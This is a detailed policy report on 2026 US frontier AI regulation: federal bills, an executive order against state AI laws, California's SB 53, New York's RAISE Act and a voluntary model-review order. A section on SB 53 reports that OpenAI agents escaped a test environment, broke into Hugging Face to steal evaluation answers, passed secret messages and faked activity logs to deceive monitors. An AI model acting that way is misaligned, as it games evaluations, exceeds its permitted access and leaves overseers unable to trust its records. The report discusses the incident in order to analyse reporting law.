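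The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill itself bars states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, so a court might have to decide whether a state law already in force counts as new.

State attorneys general could still receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block or pause their suits. An administration that wanted to be lenient with a company could take over a state's case and perhaps settle it cheaply.

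Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still opposed the limits on state law and criticised the lack of whistleblower protection, which the June draft had included. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called the omission odd because the bill sets up a confidential channel that employees could use to report incidents but would not stop their employer from firing them for doing so.

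### Anthropic's two proposals

On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. It would have let the government act against an advanced model only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Officials would have had to prove that risk to a court before blocking a model, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would have checked developers but would not have needed a licence.

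The main difference between the two bills is that under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's bill, the model could have stayed available while officials gathered evidence and argued their case. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was, and saw the company's business interests behind the bill.

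Court review could help prevent officials from abusing an emergency power to punish a company they disliked, and Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon that year. A judge could review an emergency order within days of its issue, which would provide much of the same protection as involving a court earlier without leaving the public exposed in the meantime. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

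Some critics told Tech Times UK that the bill let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The same complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act, which also sets its threshold at 50 people. Any emergency power needs a threshold, but neither bill gives a reason why the government should be unable to act on a danger to 40 people.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would be unusual because it would apply even if nobody had found a specific danger, to give testers time to look for one. Amodei opposed a general pause in AI development.

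David Sacks, who still advised Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible on its face, since Anthropic was proposing rules for its own industry and had just circulated a weaker bill that suited it better. But it is hard to see how the waiting period would shut out smaller competitors. It would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and smaller ones could use the time to catch up.

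### Stricter state laws and the end of the session

On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the outline of a SAFE AI Act in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The House plans that month were more favorable to the states because they would have kept stricter state laws in force. Federal law would have set a national minimum, and states could still have responded to dangers that Congress had missed.

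This approach easily passes Steinhauser's test, but it gives the industry much less. Developers would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state ones, so they would have little reason to lobby for the bill. Its supporters would need enough public concern to pass it without the developers' help.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 16 September, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Jacobs, urged House leaders to act. Their letter described the recent incidents as "warning shots" (quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill that month as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

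After the midterm elections on 3 November, the sponsors had only a few weeks to pass their bills. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 expires. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and find support among the new members. The SAFE AI Act still needed a full legal text.

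## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Republican leaders had twice failed to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs federal agencies to oppose those laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and competing federal rules until Congress sets a national standard. It does not cancel any state law. A year later, no court had struck one down because of the order, and officials had taken no reported legal action against the state laws that require frontier developers to disclose risks.

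### What agencies had to do

Trump opened the order by arguing that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states try to regulate conduct outside their borders, and that others push developers to build ideological bias into their models. His only example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results.

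The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Its lawyers could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempted it, or that it was otherwise unlawful. LawAI pointed out that the last ground covers any other legal argument the Justice Department can come up with.

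The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. The disclosure wording is the main threat to frontier safety laws, which are meant to make developers report on risk.

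Commerce had to make states on the list ineligible, as far as federal law allowed, for some of the money in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The restriction covered what was left after states had paid for construction, which Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put at $21 billion. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach conditions to their own discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding promise not to enforce it during the grant period.

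The order also required the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start considering, within 90 days of the Commerce list, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have imposed a new federal duty on developers, though the order did not mention dangerous capabilities. By 11 March, the FTC's chairman had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts a state law that requires AI models to change truthful outputs.

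Finally, Sacks and Kratsios had to recommend legislation to Congress. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The order allowed for more exceptions but did not list frontier safety as one. The exceptions limited only the recommendation to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

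### Why the order needs the courts

Trump's order could not preempt state AI laws by itself, because Congress had passed no statute that let him override them. The order reflects this limit by asking for legislation and telling agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Butler's article and covers EPIC's objections to each later federal move.

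The Commerce list could not void a law either. The law firm Baker Botts, in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, advised companies to keep complying with state laws already in force, because only a court could suspend them and that might take years. The administration therefore had to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution invalidated a state's law, or make the law too expensive for the state to keep.

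### How strong the legal arguments are

There was little federal AI law for state rules to conflict with, so the FTC looked for a conflict with its own statute. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as Broadband Breakfast reported. Under the FTC's theory, a state that requires a developer to change accurate answers is forcing the developer to deceive its customers. But the developer could usually obey both laws by telling customers about the change. EPIC argued in formal comments that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, and courts do not have to follow a policy statement. The theory hardly applies to frontier safety laws, because publishing a risk report does not alter a model's answers.

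The FCC would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, which would be difficult for an agency that regulates communication by wire and radio. It lost a similar argument in 2019, when a federal appeals court threw out its attempt to bar states from making their own net neutrality rules. The court found that the FCC had given up the authority over broadband that it would have needed.

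Trump's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. The government's main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork it consumes comes from other states. The Court rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it controls how businesses operate elsewhere. A state law that treats local and outside AI developers alike is therefore easier to defend. It would be more vulnerable if it controlled how a Texas company trained a model that the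 company did not offer in the state that passed the law.

The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to laws on risk disclosure, because these laws compel companies to speak. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require businesses to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's social media company, X, against part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the reports probably forced companies to express views on contested subjects. A test result showing that a model can help make a nerve agent is closer to a product warning, but a developer's estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe involves more opinion, so requiring companies to publish one might be harder to defend.

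If the federal government convinces a court that California's required risk reports violate the First Amendment, the ruling could also make it harder for the FCC, or a statute like the FRONTIER Act, to require similar reports, because the First Amendment limits Congress and federal agencies as well as states.

A spending condition leaves a state law valid, but a state that keeps the law can lose federal money. Supreme Court rulings from 1987 and 2012 require such conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. Congress holds the spending power, so an agency can add a condition only if a statute authorizes it. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to extend broadband, and in July 2025 the Senate removed a proposal that would have tied other broadband money to state AI laws. Trump's order tried to connect BEAD's purpose to state AI laws by directing the Commerce Department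 to describe how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. Such a threat would be hard to show for a law that requires a few developers to publish safety tests. A state would have more trouble proving coercion than disputing this connection, because the money is small relative to its whole budget.

### One list that held up the rest

Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), found that the Justice Department was the only agency to have met its deadline.

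| Task | Due | Known position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; later due to join a broader group |
| Commerce list of state laws | 11 March | Unpublished on 22 June, with no later sign of it |
| Broadband conditions | 11 March | States still waiting for full guidance on 30 September |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Draft released for comment on 1 July |
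| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list in June |
| Recommendation to Congress | No date | Published on 20 March |

The missing Commerce Department list mattered most. Without it, no state could lose broadband money for being listed, and the FCC's deadline, which ran from the list's publication, could not start. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the assignments as tough for agencies that had to invent policies able to survive in court.

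The broadband money stayed largely frozen, so a state that dropped its AI law to get its share sooner would have gained little. In June, the head of the Commerce agency that runs BEAD told a House hearing that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, the agency directed some of the money to a new bidding round and left other uses to a future update (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). Senators were still pressing for an answer at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

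The White House finished its recommendation to Congress, the National Policy Framework of March 2026. It was only four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". EPIC replied the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Jung read it as a sensible change of strategy, because lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time and only Congress can preempt broadly.

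The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's AI agenda, argued that a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates", the kind of rules Trump had attacked.

### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 law applied to AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to make disclosures and take steps to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect on 30 June. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the suit, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

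The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and used neither of the grounds that the order names. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law made companies prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

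The objection to the exemption is stronger, since the Supreme Court has become very sceptical of programmes that favour people by race. The argument about unintentional effects would apply well beyond AI. For decades, federal employment law has restricted hiring practices that have unjustified unequal effects, and a court that accepted the department's argument in full might put that law in doubt too.

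No judge decided either point before the law changed. On the day the department intervened, it joined xAI and Colorado's attorney general in asking for a pause. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for violations occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Jung counted this as the task force's first win, but the state had agreed to the pause and the judge had not found the law unconstitutional.

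According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May, and the new law takes effect in January 2027. It relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's lawsuit was still pending in October.

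The federal intervention probably sped up Colorado's retreat from its AI law, but that retreat had begun months earlier. Governor Polis had supported a delay, and in August 2025, before Trump's order, legislators voted to postpone the law from February to June 2026 so they could revise it. A working group set up by Polis proposed substantial changes in March 2026. However, StateScoop reported that when the Justice Department stepped in, nobody had introduced a bill based on those proposals, and only a few weeks of the legislative session remained.

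### No case against a frontier safety law

The government can use little from the Colorado case against laws on catastrophic risk. A requirement to report that a model can help with a cyberattack does not treat people differently by race or sex, so the government would need another argument.

The Justice Department again backed xAI when the company challenged a Minnesota law under the First Amendment in July 2026, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The law bans technology that creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the case has not settled how far the First Amendment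 protects such tools. xAI has appealed.

Both cases depended on a company willing to sue, and Jung expected the department to have more difficulty in cases it brought alone. Frontier developers may be reluctant to challenge disclosure laws in court, since many already publish system cards and would not want to be seen fighting to hide a danger. Anthropic has even argued that any federal preemption should be narrow, with doubts resolved in the states' favour.

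The task force may also have less time for such cases. Its only job was to challenge state laws, but *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the attorney general decided in October to fold it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will also lead the department's work on AI-related crime.

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department told companies to keep rigorous internal controls over their AI systems and fix problems quickly, but said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). If its lawyers defeated a state's frontier safety law, the department would not take over the state's role, and no federal statute yet requires equivalent reports.

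### Whether the order deterred the states

The best evidence is Babwah Brennen's (2026) count in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 39 states and 121 laws at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell by about a tenth, and the number of states passing them by about a quarter.

Some of that fall would have happened without the order. Four states, including Texas, hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years. Ten of the states without a new AI law were also still in session in July. If fear of losing broadband money had driven the decline, states with the most to lose should have been less likely to pass AI laws. States without new AI laws did have more BEAD funding on average, at $921 million compared with $742 million for the others, but Babwah Brennen expected California to pass a law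 and calculated that this would reverse the gap. There was no clear party divide either. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The order may have had more influence on what states chose to regulate. They passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products, more of them in Republican-controlled states than in Democratic ones, and 28 on data centres. Many of these laws fit the order's exceptions, though both subjects were popular anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump had singled out, almost disappeared. Axios reported that the White House also called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills it disliked. This may have worked better than the order's formal procedures because it didn't require a list of state laws or a court ruling.

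A handful of states introduced frontier safety bills in 2026, but by July only Illinois was close to enacting a full one. Its bill went further than the California and New York laws by requiring yearly outside audits. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers but did not require risk assessments or incident reports. Federal pressure may have helped slow the spread of these laws, but similar bills often fail for local reasons, and Illinois was willing to defy the federal government on the subject where the administration most wanted a single national rule.

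States can also act without passing an AI law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Even if Commerce publishes its list and the task force wins its cases, states could still use those laws to challenge a company whose public claims about safety do not match what it knows.

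## California and New York make risk disclosure a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are the closest state equivalents to the federal reporting duty Trump revoked. Both require the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents. Either state can fine a large developer that lies about these risks or breaks its own published safety rules, but neither law lets anyone stop a release.

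### How the two laws came to match

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. According to Mission Local, the vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. SB 53 requires neither, and a California Assembly committee analysis called its approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

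New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to look more like California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law by October, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three states' laws.

### What developers must publish and report

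AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their wording. Both laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both laws define catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

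A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities the company would consider dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside testers and the security of its unreleased model weights, but the company decides what to promise on each. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a description "in detail".

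Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so the laws make a common voluntary practice mandatory. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must explain what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

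California and New York require large developers to submit a confidential summary, every three months, of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are the closest thing to an early warning in either law, and they can cover models that the public has never heard of. In California a company can choose another "reasonable" schedule just by telling the state, while in New York officials must agree to the change.

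California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from the time they have good reason to believe one has occurred. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and tell the employee each month what they have done in response. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

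SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming test result could still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but would have weaker protection if the model was dangerous and the company had broken no rule. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

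### The state duties beside the federal one

| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Companies training or planning models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models); owners of large clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
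| What | Planned training, security of weights, red-team results | Safety framework, report with each model, internal-use risk summaries, critical incidents | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| To whom | Commerce Department | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the recipient may do | Ask questions and prepare, but not block a model | Pass on incident reports; the attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation | Share reports and write new reporting rules; the attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

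The state laws are harder to cancel than the federal duty was because they are statutes. They also make much more information public. But neither law requires developers to give notice of a planned training run, which was the most useful part of the federal system, or sets a lower threshold for biological models.

### What a state can do with a disclosure

Suppose a large developer finds in testing that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The finding is probably not a reportable incident, because nobody has been hurt. California might learn of it from a quarterly summary if the company was using the model internally and had assessed the risk. Otherwise, the state might learn of it from the report the company publishes on the day it releases the model.

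If that report falsely denied the danger, the attorney general could sue. Both statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly rated a risk as "low" would therefore not be liable just because it was wrong. The attorney general could also sue if the framework promised particular safeguards for such a model and the company released it without them. But if the framework allowed the release and the company described the danger accurately, the company would have complied with the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in a 2025 brief, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, that a federal law should go further and require developers not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

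Companies write their own frameworks under SB 53 and can change them. A large developer has 30 days to publish a material change, along with a justification. Read literally, this lets a company drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and announce the change on 31 March, though leaving the old framework on its website until then might count as misleading.

The fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an incident report that arrived 30 days late could bring a fine of up to $30 million. Both state laws also apply these fines only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but not face these fines.

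In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the statute does not let officials reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York's power to write rules requiring further reports is more useful, and California's emergency office has no such power.

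### The incident that SB 53 missed

The law had its first serious test after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

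*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two LawAI researchers, explains why the reporting threshold is so hard to meet. California, New York and Illinois recognise the same four types of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

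When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like an attempt to deceive their monitors. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, so it was arguably not designed to provoke this deception. The remaining question was whether the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the state's case that it did not was now weaker.

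A report might not have told officials much anyway, since SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report surprising events before anyone is hurt, and giving agencies the power to investigate. They also warn that if companies have to report only the risk assessments they choose to make, they have a reason to make fewer.

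### Filings, investigations and penalties

Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state through a Cal OES web portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents. The filings are exempt from public records requests, and the first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders do not know how many there have been. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

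The earliest public accusation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that the company had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model for which it had adopted "High" cyber safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI disputed this and, according to Nolan (2026), said that its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous language in the framework. The defence may be correct, but it also shows that vague frameworks are hard to enforce, because a court would have to decide what a company had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise.

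California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Even if the attack was not reportable under SB 53, Bonta could seek a fine under that law if OpenAI had not followed its own framework, which has to cover internal use.

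On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Alabama had no frontier AI law, and the subpoena relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an ordinary consumer law (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). As of early December 2026, California did not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and New York could not yet enforce its law.

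### What the companies want

Anthropic supported SB 53 early but said it would prefer consistent federal rules, according to Shen and Lim in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, at first, SB 53. It changed sides after the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By then OpenAI had also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026).

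According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states have to regulate AI safety because no federal statute does. The company had found and disclosed the attack itself, but it now argued that public safety should not depend on companies doing so. That argument is sound, even though the request was partly self-interested because tougher rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

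### Can states replace the federal channel?

The laws replace part of what the federal government lost. Federal officials can read every framework and model report that California makes companies publish, and large developers now face a penalty for lying in them. California may also forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, including federal policy. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims.

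California is poorly equipped to evaluate AI models. SB 53 does not give the emergency office access to models or the power to test them, and Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The office has begun to attract specialists, though, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has joined it. New York can charge large developers for the cost of running its law, which should make hiring easier.

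States face some limits that money will not fix. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security, and that the federal government will lead when a serious threat appears. States also lack the access to classified weapons research that federal testers have. They could pass their information to the federal government, but the reports that SB 53 allows California to forward do not include the internal-use summaries, which are probably the most valuable. New York is allowed to share them. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might keep some findings from the state.

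California is now considering much stronger powers. In September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, which the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom had already signed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, who could supply some of the expertise the state lacks. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether California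 should be able to halt a model.

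## The June 2026 order on voluntary review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026, less than a year and a half after cancelling Biden's reporting duty, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The order was a response to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. It gives officials a new way to learn about a dangerous model, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release. Developers can decline to take part, and the criteria for choosing which models to review cover only cyber capabilities.

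### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos, working almost entirely without human guidance, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

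Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that some experts wondered whether the warning was a marketing ploy. But this disclosure was easier to check than most, because software makers could examine the flaws themselves, and they had already patched the three described above. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones. Even David Sacks, who often accused Anthropic of scaring people, said that this time the danger was "more on the real side". Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and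 Chinese developers to release open ones within 12 to 18 months.

No federal law required Anthropic to tell officials any of this. But according to a source quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company briefed senior members of the government before the release.

### How the White House reacted

Vice President Vance, who had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" a year earlier, was among the first to take the warning seriously. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies about a week before Anthropic's partners received the model, according to Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Vance worried that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could not defend themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal story that SarkariForms reposted as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy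 into chaos*.

Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks at the Treasury on the day of Anthropic's announcement to make sure they were preparing. Bessent's concerns also reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), although Trump had said in February that the government would never do business with the company again.

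Cyberattacks were probably the easiest AI risk for this administration to accept. They fitted Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks", they threatened banks that had direct access to the Treasury secretary, and a model that could carry them out could also help defenders. An official could take the cyber risk from Mythos seriously without changing their mind about loss of control or the other dangers Vance had dismissed in Paris.

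Officials found it harder to agree on a response. Bessent thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect the financial system, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported an early plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. Another plan would have given the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted first access to new models but not the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

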